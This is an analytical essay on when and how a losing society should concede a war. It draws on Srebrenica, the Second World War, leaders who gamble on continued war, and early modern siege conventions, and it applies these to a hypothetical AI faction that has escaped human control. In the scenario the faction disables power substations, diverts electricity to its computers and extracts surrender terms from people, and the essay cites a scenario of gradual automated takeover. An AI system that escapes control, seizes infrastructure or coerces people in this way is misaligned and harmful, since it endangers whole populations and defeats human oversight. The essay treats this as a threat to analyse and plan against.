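Bosnian Serb forces took Srebrenica, a town in eastern Bosnia full of Bosniak (Bosnian Muslim) refugees, on 11 July 1995. The United Nations had declared it a safe area two years earlier, and its defenders had handed over some of their weapons under that arrangement. About 25,000 people, mostly women, children and the elderly, gathered around the UN base. The Serb forces held back the men and bused the others out of the territory. Another 10,000 to 15,000 people, nearly all men, tried to walk through the woods to government lines. Thousands surrendered on the way, some to soldiers who wore stolen UN uniforms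 and promised them safety. The Serb forces killed more than 8,000 men and boys, including almost every man they took prisoner. Several thousand of those who kept walking survived.

The Bosnian Serb leadership wanted the land without its Bosniak population. In March 1995 it ordered the army to create conditions in which the people of Srebrenica would have no hope of survival there. The Serb commanders lost nothing by promising safety, and the promise brought men out of woods where soldiers would otherwise have had to hunt for them.

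The Serb forces killed about a fifth of the people at Srebrenica, well below the 51% of a population at which surrender stops saving lives in the earlier example. Prisoners were in far greater danger, since 58% of the Soviet prisoners and almost all the captured Bosniak men died. Such killing also hurts the victor, because word spreads and other people then refuse to surrender. According to the Irish Times, German soldiers fought on in the east in 1945 partly because they feared what the Soviets would do to prisoners. An AI faction that was still fighting elsewhere would have the same reason to treat its first prisoners well, but only until the last army had given up.

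### What the loser has to trade

Kecskemeti's *Strategic Surrender* helps to explain why the losers got something in return for some of these surrenders. It distinguishes a tactical surrender, in which a surrounded or starving unit gives up, from a strategic surrender, which ends the whole war. In a strategic surrender, the loser gives up fighting capacity it still has, and the winner has a reason to offer concessions in exchange because it no longer has to destroy that capacity.

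Kecskemeti (1958) studied the surrenders of France in 1940, Italy in 1943, and Germany and Japan in 1945. France still had a powerful fleet and an overseas empire that could have fought on, and it kept partial control of its own affairs. Italy had forces that the Allies hoped to use against Germany, and they came to treat Italy almost as an ally. Japan had an emperor whose order could make millions of soldiers across Asia lay down their arms. Even Germany still had some room to act after Hitler's death. His successor, Dönitz, let units surrender to the British and Americans while others held off the Russians. By Kecskemeti's count, this let two and a half to three million soldiers and civilians escape the Red Army.

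The Irish Times judges Dönitz more harshly and calls the war's final week hugely costly, since the Red Army took 220,000 prisoners that week. Overmans counts about 94,500 German military deaths in all of May 1945. If reaching the West saved even one in twenty of those who escaped, delaying the surrender saved more Germans than died that month. This comparison leaves out the prisoners in the remaining camps and the Allied soldiers who died during the delay.

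A losing side can wait so long to surrender that it has nothing left to trade. *More About Strategic Surrender*, a letter by Phillips, the retired American general whose newspaper article had set off the political controversy over Kecskemeti's book, quotes the book's warning about nuclear war. Destruction on that scale would stop nearly all organised activity, so the loser would have no working society or forces left to hand over. A country whose water, transport and government had collapsed would likewise have no working society to offer an AI faction that wanted working power stations and people to run them.

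The theory explains why a winner would promise something, but not why it would keep the promise. The men who came out of the woods near Srebrenica also gave up their ability to resist, and got nothing for it. Ayres objects that a surrender's success depends largely on knowing what will happen afterwards. He writes that in June 1940 nobody had any idea what a totalitarian conqueror could do to a helpless country.

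### The demand for unconditional surrender

At Casablanca in January 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill announced that they would accept only unconditional surrender. According to Strachan, they did so to placate Stalin, who wanted them to open a second front in Europe that year and might otherwise have made a separate peace.

Kecskemeti thought the policy of unconditional surrender was a mistake. If the winner refuses to deal with the enemy's government and waits for it to collapse, there may be nobody left with the authority to order a surrender. The policy also made it harder for the Allies to get what they wanted from a defeated enemy. After Mussolini fell on 25 July 1943, they took until 8 September to agree and announce an armistice with Italy's new government. Germany used those six weeks to move troops in, then seized most of the country and captured hundreds of thousands of Italian soldiers.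 Eisenhower, the Allied commander, wished he could have settled the matter without waiting for both Washington and London, as he could have in the days of sailing ships. Kecskemeti traced the policy to a view of war as a crusade against evil governments, and argued that countries with nuclear weapons would have to accept less than unconditional surrender.

The case for the demand rests on distrust. An essay on Rorotoko, a website where scholars introduce their books, points out that a country may insist on complete victory despite the losses if it expects the enemy to rebuild and attack again. The Allies had seen Germany do that after 1918. Neither Germany nor Japan has started a war since 1945, although long occupations and new alliances are a large part of the reason.

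The Allied demand for unconditional surrender probably added little to the death toll of the war with Germany. Kershaw lists it among the reasons Germany fought on, but gives more weight to Hitler's personal control over the decision, and Hitler would have refused milder terms too. The demand may have led to more deaths in Japan, where the government was split over terms. An AI faction that expected humans to rebuild and try to shut it down would have the same reason as the Allies to demand unconditional surrender.

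### How much these comparisons can prove

These famous cases are unusual. *How wars end* (2022), from the Dutch research institute HCSS, counts 63 wars between states from 1946 to 2005. Only 21% ended in total victory for one side, while 30% ended in a ceasefire and 16% in a peace agreement. Most losing governments had choices other than surrender and destruction. Also, the Soviet prisoners surrendered as soldiers and the men of Srebrenica as a town, and no government surrendered on behalf of either group.

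Nobody can observe what an earlier surrender would have led to, either. The table for Germany assumes that everyone stopped fighting on the chosen date. But the officers who tried to kill Hitler in July 1944 hoped for a deal with the West, and some wanted to keep fighting in the east. *Killing Hitler*, a work of alternative history, imagines that they succeed. German generals then withdraw from France in good order, which saves about 250,000 men, and defend one river line after another. In that version, Hitler's death makes the German army more effective, and there is no reason to expect an early peace.

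Surrender looks like an easier choice in hindsight than it was at the time, because a government at war has to decide when to surrender without knowing how the war will end. Römer treats Germany's position as hopeless from the summer of 1944, while Kershaw dates the point of no return to the failed Ardennes offensive that December. By Overmans's figures, about 950,000 German soldiers died between the end of July and the end of December, so the estimate of how many lives surrender would have saved changes by nearly a million depending on which date is used.

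### Signs that a victor will let people live

The best guide to whether people survived surrender in these cases is whether the victor had a use for them. Germany wanted Danish farmers at work and the United States wanted a functioning Japan, while the Bosnian Serb leadership wanted the valley cleared of Bosniaks. Soviet prisoners were more likely to survive once Germany ran short of workers. A society could partly judge an AI faction's need for people by finding out whether they still run its power stations and repair its cables, and whether it is building machines to replace them. If it is, that need may not protect people for long.

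Surrender also protects people less when feeding and housing them would use up something the victor wants. Germany gave this reason for refusing to accept Leningrad's surrender. An AI faction would not want food, but it might want the electricity, water and land that people need. Engineers could compare its building plans with the local supply of each. A faction that already rations power to towns so that it can run more computers is putting computing ahead of the residents' needs.

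How a victor treats the people it already controls is the most direct evidence of how it will treat those who surrender. The Germans' treatment of Soviet prisoners was visible within months of the invasion. In the country of forty million, doctors and refugees from the north could report who is dying under the AI systems' control and whether anyone is trying to prevent it. Reports need to cover each group separately, since at Srebrenica the same soldiers who put women on buses shot their husbands and sons. Good treatment is weaker evidence than bad, because a faction that wants the rest of the country to surrender has a reason to behave well until that happens.

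Demands that grow as the loser disarms are another bad sign. A French Ministry of Defence note on capitulation cites Rome's demand that Carthage surrender completely. In 149 BC, after Carthage had sent hostages and handed over its weapons, the Romans announced that its people must also abandon the city. The Carthaginians made new weapons and held out for three years. A society that hands over its means of resistance in stages can watch for the same pattern in an AI faction's demands.

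A victor that means to spare people can do so only if its forces obey. A government can test whether they do by asking for a truce in one province at a fixed hour and seeing whether every attack there stops.

A victor's ultimate aims are its hardest feature to observe. The German plans for starvation and the Bosnian Serb order of March 1995 were internal documents, but leaders of both regimes had spoken openly for years about the people they wanted gone. An AI faction may have no such public record, though copies of the models it developed from might offer clues.

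## Why leaders keep fighting after defeat is likely

A government can know that it is losing, have good evidence that the enemy would spare its people, and still refuse to concede. The president, cabinet members or military commanders who make the decision may lose their jobs, their freedom or their lives if they concede. The calculations so far omit this risk because they treat a society as one decision-maker. Some leaders will prolong a losing war because only an unlikely victory would save them, which political scientists call gambling for resurrection.

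### A losing president's choice

The president of the country of forty million people has an army with about a 5% chance of winning. Suppose the president values staying in office at 10, a safe retirement at 6, and prison or death at 0, and that victory would keep the president in office. If any defeat would lead to prison, conceding is worth 0 to the president and fighting on is worth 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. The president does better by fighting on, even though another year of war would kill two million people.

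The choice depends on what would happen to the president after each kind of defeat:

| The president's fate | Conceding now | Losing later | Fighting on, with a 5% chance of victory | Better for the president |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prison after any defeat | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Fight on |
| Safe retirement after any defeat | 6 | 6 | 6.2 | Fight on |
| Safe retirement after conceding, prison after losing later | 6 | 0 | 0.5 | Concede |

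In the second row, the president risks nothing worse than retirement but still gains by fighting on, because losing later is no worse than conceding now. Let W be the value to the leader of winning, C of conceding now and L of losing later, and let p be the chance of victory. The leader gains by fighting on when

p(W − C) > (1 − p)(C − L).

This is the society's rule from earlier without the term for further losses, though a leader who cares about the dead would include part of that term. In the second row, the president would change course if losing later were just 0.22 worse than conceding now. When victory is this unlikely, a small reward for stopping in time is enough to change a leader's decision.

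### Why the public punishes leaders who lose

Voters could remove the incentive to gamble by forgiving leaders who concede, but the threat of losing office also discourages leaders from starting reckless wars. *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) treats a leader as the public's agent, someone who acts for others and knows more than they do. The public can't tell whether a war was a sensible choice at the time, so it has to judge the leader by how the war turns out. It will sometimes throw out a leader who made the best possible decision.

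Suppose a leader's office is worth 10 in peacetime and 12 after a victory, and the public removes any leader who loses, leaving them with 0. The leader will start a war only if 12p is more than 10, which requires at least an 83% chance of winning. If the public forgave every defeat, the leader would gain by starting a war however small the chance of winning. If a war then goes badly and the chance of victory falls to 5%, conceding is worth 0 to a leader who faces removal and fighting on is worth 0.6. The threat of removal that deterred reckless wars now gives the leader a reason to continue this one. Downs and Rocke conclude that a public which wants to deter adventurous leaders will also have some leaders who continue wars that a well-informed public would end.

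### What has happened to leaders who lost

Goemans (2008) finds in *Which Way Out?* that about 8% of leaders who left office under their country's normal rules suffered exile, prison or death, compared with 80% of those removed by a coup or other irregular process. International conflict had little effect on the risk of a normal removal but a significant effect on the risk of an irregular one. A leader may therefore fear a coup after a defeat more than losing the next election.

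In an earlier article, *Fighting for Survival*, Goemans (2000) compared democracies, dictatorships and mixed regimes. A mixed regime contains several competing groups but shuts much of the population out of power. Among the three, only leaders of mixed regimes tend to lose power and suffer further punishment whether the defeat is moderate or disastrous. Like the president in the table's first row, they have little to gain from accepting a moderate defeat. Goemans finds that wars in which a mixed regime is losing last longer and kill more soldiers on both sides.

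Debs and Goemans (2010), in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, argue that leaders are more willing to make concessions when the result of a war has less effect on how long they stay in office and when losing office is less dangerous. Democratic leaders depend relatively little on the result of a war to stay in office and fare relatively well after losing office, so by this argument an elected government should find it easier to concede. This is only a general tendency, since an elected president who expected prison after a defeat would have the same reason as a dictator to keep fighting.

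### Germany in 1917 and 1918

Goemans's main example is the German Empire, a mixed regime. German men could vote for the national parliament, the Reichstag, but the chancellor answered to the Kaiser, and Prussia, the largest state, gave richer men more voting power. From 1916 the generals Paul von Hindenburg and Erich Ludendorff led the Supreme Command and increasingly overruled civilian ministers.

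Germany's government asked for more as it learned it was losing the First World War, though a government in that position would normally ask for less. *War Aims and War Aims Discussions (Germany)* (Löffelbein, 2017) describes how the Supreme Command and its nationalist allies pursued ever more excessive aims. Goemans's explanation is that the rulers had demanded huge sacrifices from people who had little say in government, and feared that a peace without large gains would bring revolution, or reforms that ended their rule. A modest defeat would therefore be about as bad for them as a crushing one, and a modest peace wouldn't be much better.

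In January 1917 Germany decided to let its submarines sink ships without warning, although this was likely to bring the United States into the war, as it did that April. In July the Reichstag voted for a peace without annexations. The Supreme Command responded by helping to organise the new Fatherland Party, which supported conquest. According to The National Interest's *The Great War*, the generals were by then fighting for aims that required total victory, with less and less hope of achieving it. They also saw the war as a struggle against socialists and liberals inside Germany.

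In March 1918, after Russia had left the war, Germany attacked in the west. Prince Max of Baden later recalled that when he asked Ludendorff what would happen if the offensive failed, Ludendorff answered that Germany would have to perish. By July the attacks had left nearly 700,000 German soldiers dead, wounded or missing, and the Allies then drove the German army back. On 29 September Ludendorff told the Kaiser that Germany needed an armistice at once. He wanted the parties in the Reichstag to join the government so that they would have to ask for the armistice.

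Goemans holds that German leaders fought on although they realised they were losing, but their state of mind is hard to establish. Gerwarth's review of *1917*, a history by David Stevenson, describes Ludendorff as optimistic in November 1917. Russia was almost out of the war, Italy had just suffered a severe defeat, and few American troops had reached France, so attacking before more arrived could have been a reasonable attempt to win. *Absolute Destruction*, a history of German military culture, offers another explanation. It attributes the all-or-nothing offensive to habits of thought that led the Supreme Command to keep repeating the same tactic after it had failed. If so, guaranteeing the generals' pensions might not have stopped them from gambling.

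Germany also had no generous offer to refuse. According to 1914-1918-Online's *Peace Initiatives*, peace initiatives failed because each side regarded the other's minimum terms as a defeat. Fear of punishment at home helps explain why Germany's minimum was so high. The Supreme Command insisted on keeping some control over Belgium, although Britain had gone to war over Belgian independence and giving way might have divided the Allies. A general who only hoped to win quickly would have had less reason to rule out giving way on Belgium.

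The leaders' punishment was milder than they had feared. The Kaiser lived in the Netherlands until he died in 1941, Ludendorff returned from Sweden after a few months, and Germans elected Hindenburg president in 1925.

### Leaders whom the public can blame

Germany's form of government did not change between the March offensive and the request for an armistice six months later, although its ministers did. A country's regime type can't explain why one leader fights on and the next one stops. In *The Decider's Dilemma*, Croco (2011) looks at whether the public can blame a particular leader for the war. Croco calls leaders culpable if they were in charge when the war began, or if they took over during it and have a political connection to a culpable predecessor. Croco finds that the public tends to punish culpable leaders who lose, but not other leaders who lose. In *Peace at What Price?*, Croco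 (2015) argues that the two kinds of leader therefore fight wars very differently.

Croco also finds that culpable leaders are more likely to achieve favourable outcomes. This complicates the case against them, because fear of punishment may make a leader try harder, and some of the additional fighting may win the society better terms. But the difference could also arise from how non-culpable leaders come to power. By Croco's definition, only a leader who takes over during a war can be non-culpable. *Understanding Leader Behavior* covers 85 wars, 291 warring states and 396 leaders, so at most roughly 105 leaders could meet that definition. Countries often change leaders when a war is going badly, so these successors may get worse results because they start from a worse position. Croco allows for the balance of forces and the enemy's aims, but leaders were not assigned to wars at random.

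*Leader Incentives and the Termination of Civil War* (Prorok 2013) extends the idea to rebel leaders as well as governments, using a random sample of civil wars between 1980 and 2010. When a culpable leader was in power, the war was less likely to end and the leader less likely to make concessions. Total defeats and major victories were both more likely, as expected if these leaders were gambling. Prorok also checks the motive and finds that culpable leaders who fought badly were more likely to be punished than other leaders who fought badly.

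Prorok's main case is Angola, where Jonas Savimbi had led the rebel movement UNITA since it was founded in 1966. He signed a peace agreement in 1991 but returned to war after losing an election the next year, and a second agreement in 1994 also failed. Government soldiers killed him in February 2002, and UNITA's remaining leaders signed a ceasefire within six weeks. Prorok argues that Savimbi feared punishment from both the government and rivals inside UNITA. But the army had nearly destroyed UNITA by 2002, so its new leaders might have stopped fighting whatever they thought would happen to them.

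Prorok compares culpable leaders with similar non-culpable ones, but this can account only for differences recorded in the data. A leader who starts a war may be more stubborn than one who inherits it, and would then fight longer even without fear of punishment.

Even if all these findings hold, they may explain few of the deadliest wars. Weisiger argues that leaders can continue a war against the public's interest only while they can persuade people that it serves that interest. Bad news from the front makes this harder, and it comes faster in intense wars, so wars driven by leaders' interests can be long or intense but not both. Weisiger attributes the few wars that are both long and intense, including the First World War, mainly to the distrust of the enemy described earlier. Weisiger and Goemans therefore disagree about Germany, although leaders' interests and distrust can prolong the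 same war. A president who fears prison has a strong reason to tell the public that the enemy would break any agreement, and that claim may be true.

### When leaders lost their way out

Exile usually protects a frightened leader better than a deal with opponents at home. Once the opponents take power, they can break a promise to leave the old leader alone, but they can't easily reach someone living abroad. In 1979 Idi Amin of Uganda fled as enemy forces approached his capital, and he spent the rest of his life in comfort in Saudi Arabia. In 2011 Muammar Gaddafi of Libya had several offers of sanctuary but fought until rebels killed him.

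Krcmaric's *The Price of Justice* (2014) traces the change to October 1998, when British police arrested the former Chilean leader Augusto Pinochet in London. It was the first time a foreign country had arrested a former head of state for international crimes. Krcmaric compares leaders who had presided over the killing of at least 1,000 civilians with leaders who had not. (Krcmaric calls the first group "culpable" for atrocities, whereas Croco uses the word for responsibility for entering a war.) From 1960 to 1997 the two groups went into exile at almost the same rate. From 1998 to 2010 the first group was about seven times less likely to go into exile in a given year. The published version, *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (2018), puts the figure at about six.

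Exile is rare, so these figures are uncertain. The working paper's 95% confidence interval runs from a one-third drop in the odds of exile to a 98% drop. The results do hold up against some obvious alternative explanations. The two groups behaved alike between 1989 and 1997, so the end of the Cold War is unlikely to explain them. Krcmaric estimated the year of the sharpest break from the data and got 1997. Krcmaric also tested whether the leaders who still killed civilians after 1998 were already unusually reckless, and found no sign that this explained the result.

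Civil wars that began after 1998 also differed from earlier ones. In 94 of these later conflicts between a government and a rebel group, wars under leaders responsible for mass killing were about half as likely to end at any given time as wars under other leaders. In 268 earlier conflicts, there was no reliable difference.

### A leader at war with an AI faction

All this evidence comes from wars between people, and nobody knows how well it would apply to a conflict with an AI faction. The public might well blame leaders for building the AI systems, connecting them to the grid or releasing them from human control. Those leaders would then be culpable in much the same way as leaders who start a war, and there could be many of them. A new president from another party would normally be free of blame, but if every large party had supported the data centres, it might be hard to find a successor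 the public didn't blame.

People outside government might also be blamed. A general staff would need the companies that built the AI systems to say whether anyone could still disable them, and an executive facing prison has a reason to claim that a fix is coming soon. The government should also ask engineers who did not help build the systems.

In a war with an AI faction, leaders would probably have an even larger information advantage over the public than Downs and Rocke had in mind. Few citizens could check a claim that engineers had found a flaw in the AI systems. A president could also dismiss reports of defeat as the faction's fabrications, and some of them might be. If the public is slower to believe bad news in such a war, Weisiger's limit on leaders would be weaker, and a president could gamble for longer.

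The faction could stop leaders from gambling on continued war by promising them personal safety, but that might lead them to concede too early. Suppose victory is worth 10 to the president and prison is worth 0. The faction offers a comfortable life worth 9, and the president believes the offer. If losing the war would still mean prison, the president gains by conceding whenever the chance of victory is below 90%. The president could therefore surrender the army even when the country is more likely to win than lose.

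A promise to keep a few hundred officials alive and comfortable might also be more credible than one to the whole population. Keeping it would take few resources, and if the faction treats the first officials well, leaders elsewhere will be more willing to accept. The country could not infer from such a deal how the faction would treat everyone else.

Human leaders with a safe exit have sometimes taken it at a bad moment. President Ashraf Ghani fled Afghanistan on 15 August 2021, and the Taliban entered Kabul the same day. Zalmay Khalilzad, the American envoy, later said that Ghani's departure wrecked an arrangement to keep the Taliban out of Kabul for two weeks while the two sides negotiated a transfer of power. Ghani's government was collapsing anyway, so staying would probably have changed only how it ended. Volodymyr Zelenskyy turned down a similar chance to leave in 2022.

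### Giving leaders a reason to stop

Replacing a culpable leader is the most direct remedy, because the successor has less to fear from conceding. In June 1940 the French prime minister, Paul Reynaud, resigned in favour of Philippe Pétain, who asked Germany for an armistice the next day. Pétain's government then imprisoned Reynaud and tried Édouard Daladier, who had led France into the war. A culpable leader who saw this would have good reason not to resign. Leaders also have much more reason to gamble on continuing the war if they expect a coup rather than a vote of no confidence, because by Goemans's figures they are far more likely to face prison or death after a coup.

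The successor may also be blamed for the defeat. Matthias Erzberger, a civilian politician who had called for a negotiated peace in 1917, signed the armistice for Germany in November 1918. The generals let him sign it, and nationalists accused civilians like him of betraying an undefeated army. Two nationalists murdered him in 1921. A new government that means to concede should first get the old commanders to state publicly that they can't win.

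An amnesty leaves the leader in place but makes conceding less dangerous. In the first row of the table, where any defeat means prison, suppose the president gives an amnesty a probability q of lasting. Conceding is then worth 6q, and it beats fighting on when

6q > 10p.

With a 5% chance of victory, the president should accept even if the amnesty has only a one-in-eleven chance of lasting, but with a 30% chance of victory, the amnesty would need to be more likely than not to last. A doubtful amnesty therefore gives a leader little reason to concede early in a losing war but may be enough near the end. Leaders have reason to doubt an amnesty because later governments can cancel it. In 2003, Argentina canceled laws that had protected officers who killed and tortured people under military rule.

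Forgiving leaders also weakens the deterrent that Downs and Rocke describe, and a society would presumably want officials to fear the consequences of releasing dangerous AI systems. It could pardon leaders for conceding but still prosecute them for the release. They would still have a reason to gamble on victory if winning would spare them that prosecution, and the public rarely prosecutes leaders who win. By the earlier formula, an amnesty with a deadline works better because it makes losing later worse for leaders than conceding now.

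Exile protects a leader from successors who might cancel an amnesty, but only as long as the host country keeps its promise. Charles Taylor of Liberia gave up power in 2003 in return for refuge in Nigeria, which handed him over for trial three years later under pressure from the United States and others. He is serving fifty years in prison. In *The Justice Dilemma*, Krcmaric argues that the threat of prosecution both deters atrocities and prolongs wars, so making exile safe again would also weaken that deterrent. The Foreign Service Journal (2021), reviewing the book, suggests that the longer wars might at least be less violent, and that governments need not give up on accountability.

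In a war with an AI faction, a host would also have to be beyond the faction's reach. The systems in the example run in a dozen countries, and if most of humanity were at war with them, there might be no safe host. Only the faction itself could then protect a leader, and it would want a surrender in return.

A society can reduce both dangers by separating a leader's safety from the decision to concede. It could guarantee a culpable president a safe retirement for resigning by a certain date, whether or not the next government accepts the enemy's terms, and make it a crime for any official to accept a private promise of safety from the AI faction. The president would then gain nothing by prolonging the war past that date or by betraying the country. But this works only if the president agrees to resign, which is one reason to consider rules that take the decision to concede away from leaders.

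## Rules that fix in advance when to concede

A concession rule is an advance commitment to concede when stated conditions hold. A country could adopt one in peacetime, before any leader's future depends on winning. The rule's trigger is the observable condition that brings it into effect. For example, a parliament might require the government to ask for terms once the army has less than two weeks' fuel and no ally is coming.

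### The parts of a rule

The rule must name both a trigger and someone to certify that it has happened. If that person is the president, the rule adds little. The rule also needs minimum acceptable terms, because otherwise the country would have to concede even to an enemy that planned to kill everyone. Someone must give the order to stop fighting, and soldiers must have reason to obey it. The drafters must decide how much of the rule to publish and how a later government could revoke it.

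The trigger replaces the comparison described earlier between accepting the terms on offer and fighting on. That comparison depends on the chance of victory, which a frightened or ambitious leader can easily misstate, whereas the amount of fuel in a tank is harder to misstate. But a simple trigger will sometimes require a concession when fighting on would be better.

### Why bind a later government

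In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast and ignore his orders until the ship has passed. The political theorist Jon Elster calls this precommitment, or self-binding. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* (2000) to his book *Ulysses Unbound*, he separates people's reasons for binding themselves from the devices they use to do it.

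A country that may one day lose a war has several reasons to decide in advance when it would concede. Once the war has begun, its leaders may gain personally from fighting on, as the previous section described. The public's judgement may also change, because past losses can make people value victory more highly. The military historian John Lynn, in *Leaving the Fight*, observes that losses wear down the will to fight only in the long run. By December 1914 the war plans of the great European powers had failed. Lynn thinks a return to the pre-war situation would have served Europe well, but that too much honour was at stake for anyone to consider it.

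Precommitment doesn't always favour peace. Elster points out that people bind themselves against anger but also bind themselves to anger to get their way. A country could pass a law against ever surrendering, hoping its enemies would ask for less.

Elster once treated constitutions as self-binding, but came to doubt this after the historian Jens Arup Seip objected that in politics people only try to bind others. Elster thinks Seip overstated the point but was closer to the truth than his own earlier view. A concession rule fits Seip's description well, since the parliament that passes it is mostly binding a future president and future soldiers. In a person, one part may plan ahead while another gives in to temptation, but no part of a society is automatically the one that plans. The rule therefore needs some other claim to authority, which a later section examines.

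The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron points out that a drinker who gives a friend the car keys is relying on the friend's judgement. If the drinker's child falls ill at midnight, the friend has to decide whether the promise to keep the keys still applies. The certifiers of a concession rule would face similar surprises. Leaders can pressure them if they are allowed to use their judgement, but without that discretion the rule could force a surrender the day before an ally arrives.

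### The breach in the wall

The closest precedent comes from European sieges of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. *Sieges in the Long Eighteenth Century* (Daly, 2022) describes how attackers surrounded a fortified town, dug a trench parallel to its walls and set up guns. They then dug zigzag approaches and further parallel trenches until their heavy guns were close enough to knock a hole in the main wall. A hole wide enough for assault troops to enter was called a practicable breach. Louis XIV's chief engineer, Vauban, suggested 41 days as a guide to the length of a typical siege.

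Before the digging began, the attacking commander invited the town's governor to discuss terms. The governor nearly always refused. The attacker usually repeated the offer as the siege went on, but the terms were likely to get worse. Once the wall had a breach that troops could get through, the governor had to choose between surrendering and facing an assault.

A governor who surrendered in time signed a document that listed what would happen to the soldiers and townspeople. Civilians normally kept their lives and property. At best, the soldiers received the honours of war, which let them march out and rejoin their own army (Lynn, 2025, *The Honors of War in Early Modern Surrender, 1650–1789*). At worst, they became prisoners. If the governor refused and the attackers took the town by storm, custom allowed them to kill the garrison and sack the town.

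Jurists defended this custom, though many urged restraint. According to the Lieber Institute's *The Sack of Cities* (2026), the custom's supporters saw a sack as vengeance for the attackers' casualties, a warning to other towns, and a reward for soldiers who had risked their lives in the breach.

A governor who surrendered a fortress too early risked punishment by his own ruler. In 1703 Count d'Arco surrendered Breisach, on the Rhine, after 13 days, although he had orders to defend it to the last man and enough troops to hold out much longer. A court condemned him, and he was beheaded. Frederick the Great had the commander of Glatz executed after the Austrians took that fortress by surprise in 1760. Rulers could also disapprove of holding out too long. In 1710 Louis XIV reportedly told an overzealous officer at Béthune that playing the hero at the wrong time would make him a laughing stock.

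Once the wall was breached, a governor could usually surrender without disgrace, provided no relief was on its way. Using the breach as the threshold protected the ruler from a governor who might surrender too early and the town from one who might hold out too long.

The Duke of Marlborough conducted 26 sieges in the Low Countries during the War of the Spanish Succession (1701–14), and all of them ended in a negotiated surrender without his troops storming the town. The convention was only part of the reason, because heavier siege guns had also made a breach harder to defend. The earlier stages of a siege were still dangerous. At Lille in 1708, about 12,000 of the besiegers were killed or wounded.

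### Why the convention held, and how it failed

The War of the Spanish Succession included at least 115 sieges. An army that besieged one town might have to defend another the next year. If it massacred a garrison that had yielded, it could expect the same treatment, and the next garrison would have less reason to yield. Daly attributes the customs to this reciprocity and to a code of honour that officers across Europe shared.

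The convention was weaker where enemies did not share that code. In 1737 Russian troops massacred much of the Ottoman garrison at Ochakov, although it had raised a white flag and capitulated. Religious hatred also weakened the convention in earlier wars. When the Dutch town of Haarlem surrendered in 1573, the Duke of Alba had its garrison killed despite earlier assurances.

Both sides could also see the breach, which helped, although they could still disagree about whether attackers could use it. At Bergen-op-Zoom in 1747, the Dutch defenders thought the breach in their wall was too small. French troops attacked through it by surprise and sacked the town, killing an estimated 2,000 civilians.

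Some enemies have agreed in writing on what would trigger a surrender. In 1333 the governor of Berwick, a Scottish town under siege by Edward III of England, got a truce by promising to surrender if no relief came by 11 July. He handed over twelve hostages, including his son. On the last day about 200 Scottish horsemen fought their way in, and the defenders said this was relief. Edward said it didn't count, because the horsemen had come from the direction of England, and hanged the governor's son outside the walls. A second agreement named three events that would count as relief and set a new deadline, sunset on 19 July. The Scottish army attacked at Halidon Hill that day and was crushed. Berwick surrendered the next day, and its people were free to leave with their belongings.

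The first agreement failed because it left "relief" undefined and the enemy decided what it meant. The second worked for the town, but the Scottish army fought a disastrous battle to meet the deadline. Similarly, a president who expects a modern trigger to be met could order a desperate offensive to prevent it.

A ruler could also cancel the convention for his own side, as Napoleon did in 1810 when he ordered his fortress commanders to go on fighting after a breach. Daly (2022), in *Surrender*, adds that military culture had by then come to admire obstinate defence. French garrisons in Spain obeyed the order at Ciudad Rodrigo, Badajoz and San Sebastián, and the British stormed all three towns. The soldiers spared the garrisons but plundered the Spanish inhabitants, who had no part in the decision to fight on. At Badajoz and San Sebastián they also committed rape and murder. The Lieber Institute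 puts the civilian dead at Badajoz at around 125.

A war with an AI faction might lack much of what supported the siege convention. A society would probably surrender only once, so it couldn't retaliate for a broken promise in the next war. AI systems that learned from human writing would know the customs of war but might not care about them. The victor would also have to keep its promises for longer. A garrison granted the honours of war reached safety within days, whereas the country of forty million would need its enemy to keep supplying power for years.

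There might not be a visible breach either. In *TASRA* (2023), the computer scientists Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell describe a fictional network of automated companies that slowly stops serving human needs. Auditors learn little, and the change is so gradual that people struggle to act together before it becomes irreversible. A society in such a conflict might never agree on when it began to lose.

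### A rule for the country of forty million

The country in the running example is easier, because engineers can count its substations. Suppose that 60 substations supplied the south when the war began. The AI systems disable one every four days, and repair crews restore one every nine. The country therefore loses five every 36 days, so it will have 40 left on day 144 and none on day 432. Its parliament might have adopted the following rule before the war:

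| Part | Provision |
|---|---|
| Trigger | On two counts fourteen days apart, 40 or fewer substations are working, and no ally has promised in writing to send forces within sixty days. A working substation is one that has carried half its normal load for 24 hours. |
| Certifiers | Two engineers, a judge, a doctor and a retired general. None may hold government office or have helped to build the AI systems. Four of the five must sign. |
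| Least acceptable terms | Power and water return to the north within three days. The enemy delivers 200 generators and a year's fuel before it receives the rest of the grid. The army keeps its weapons and the cable sites for at least a year. |
| Carrying it out | The deputy chief of the general staff orders a ceasefire on signed paper, which officers deliver by hand. Depots stop issuing fuel for attacks. |
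| Publicity | The government publishes everything except the least acceptable terms. |
| Revocation | Parliament can repeal the rule by a simple majority until the first count reaches 40. After that, a two-thirds majority can suspend it once, for thirty days, and only if an ally has joined the war or engineers have shown that they can disable the enemy's systems. |

The threshold is 40 substations because the country would still have its army and cable sites to bargain with at that point. A threshold of five would be better proof of defeat but might come too late to obtain any terms. Publishing the number could also change what the AI systems choose to attack, which the next section examines.

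In the magazine article *Ulysses Unbound*, which shares its title with Elster's book, the political economist Krzysztof Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know whether to trust the Ulysses who gave the first order or the one now shouting from the mast. The revocation clause favours the earlier parliament once the trigger is close, but lets the later one respond to two kinds of real news. That list may be too short. For example, an enemy might begin killing prisoners, and the certifiers would then have to decide whether its promises could meet the minimum terms at all.

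### The rule in a losing war

The engineers count 40 working substations on day 144 and 38 on day 158. The president objects that three more are running on mobile transformers, for a total of 41. The certifiers visit all three and find that only one has carried half its normal load for 24 hours, so the count is 39. Four of the certifiers sign on day 161, and the retired general refuses. If the rule had left "working" undefined, as the first Berwick agreement left "relief", the president could have prolonged the argument for weeks.

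The president then orders the deputy chief to ignore the certificate. *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) quotes Spinoza's argument that ministers who refuse an order that breaks a fundamental law are still obeying the king, just as Ulysses's crew obeyed him by leaving him tied up. A deputy chief might find that argument easier to accept with the army's fuel depots already closed to new attacks. Elster's earlier book, *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), likewise required precommitment to change something in the outside world, because a firm resolution is too easy to abandon.

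The AI systems' existing offer falls short of the minimum because it doesn't include the generators. The deputy chief asks for them, and on day 171 the systems agree. If the systems had refused, the rule wouldn't have required a concession, and the war would have continued.

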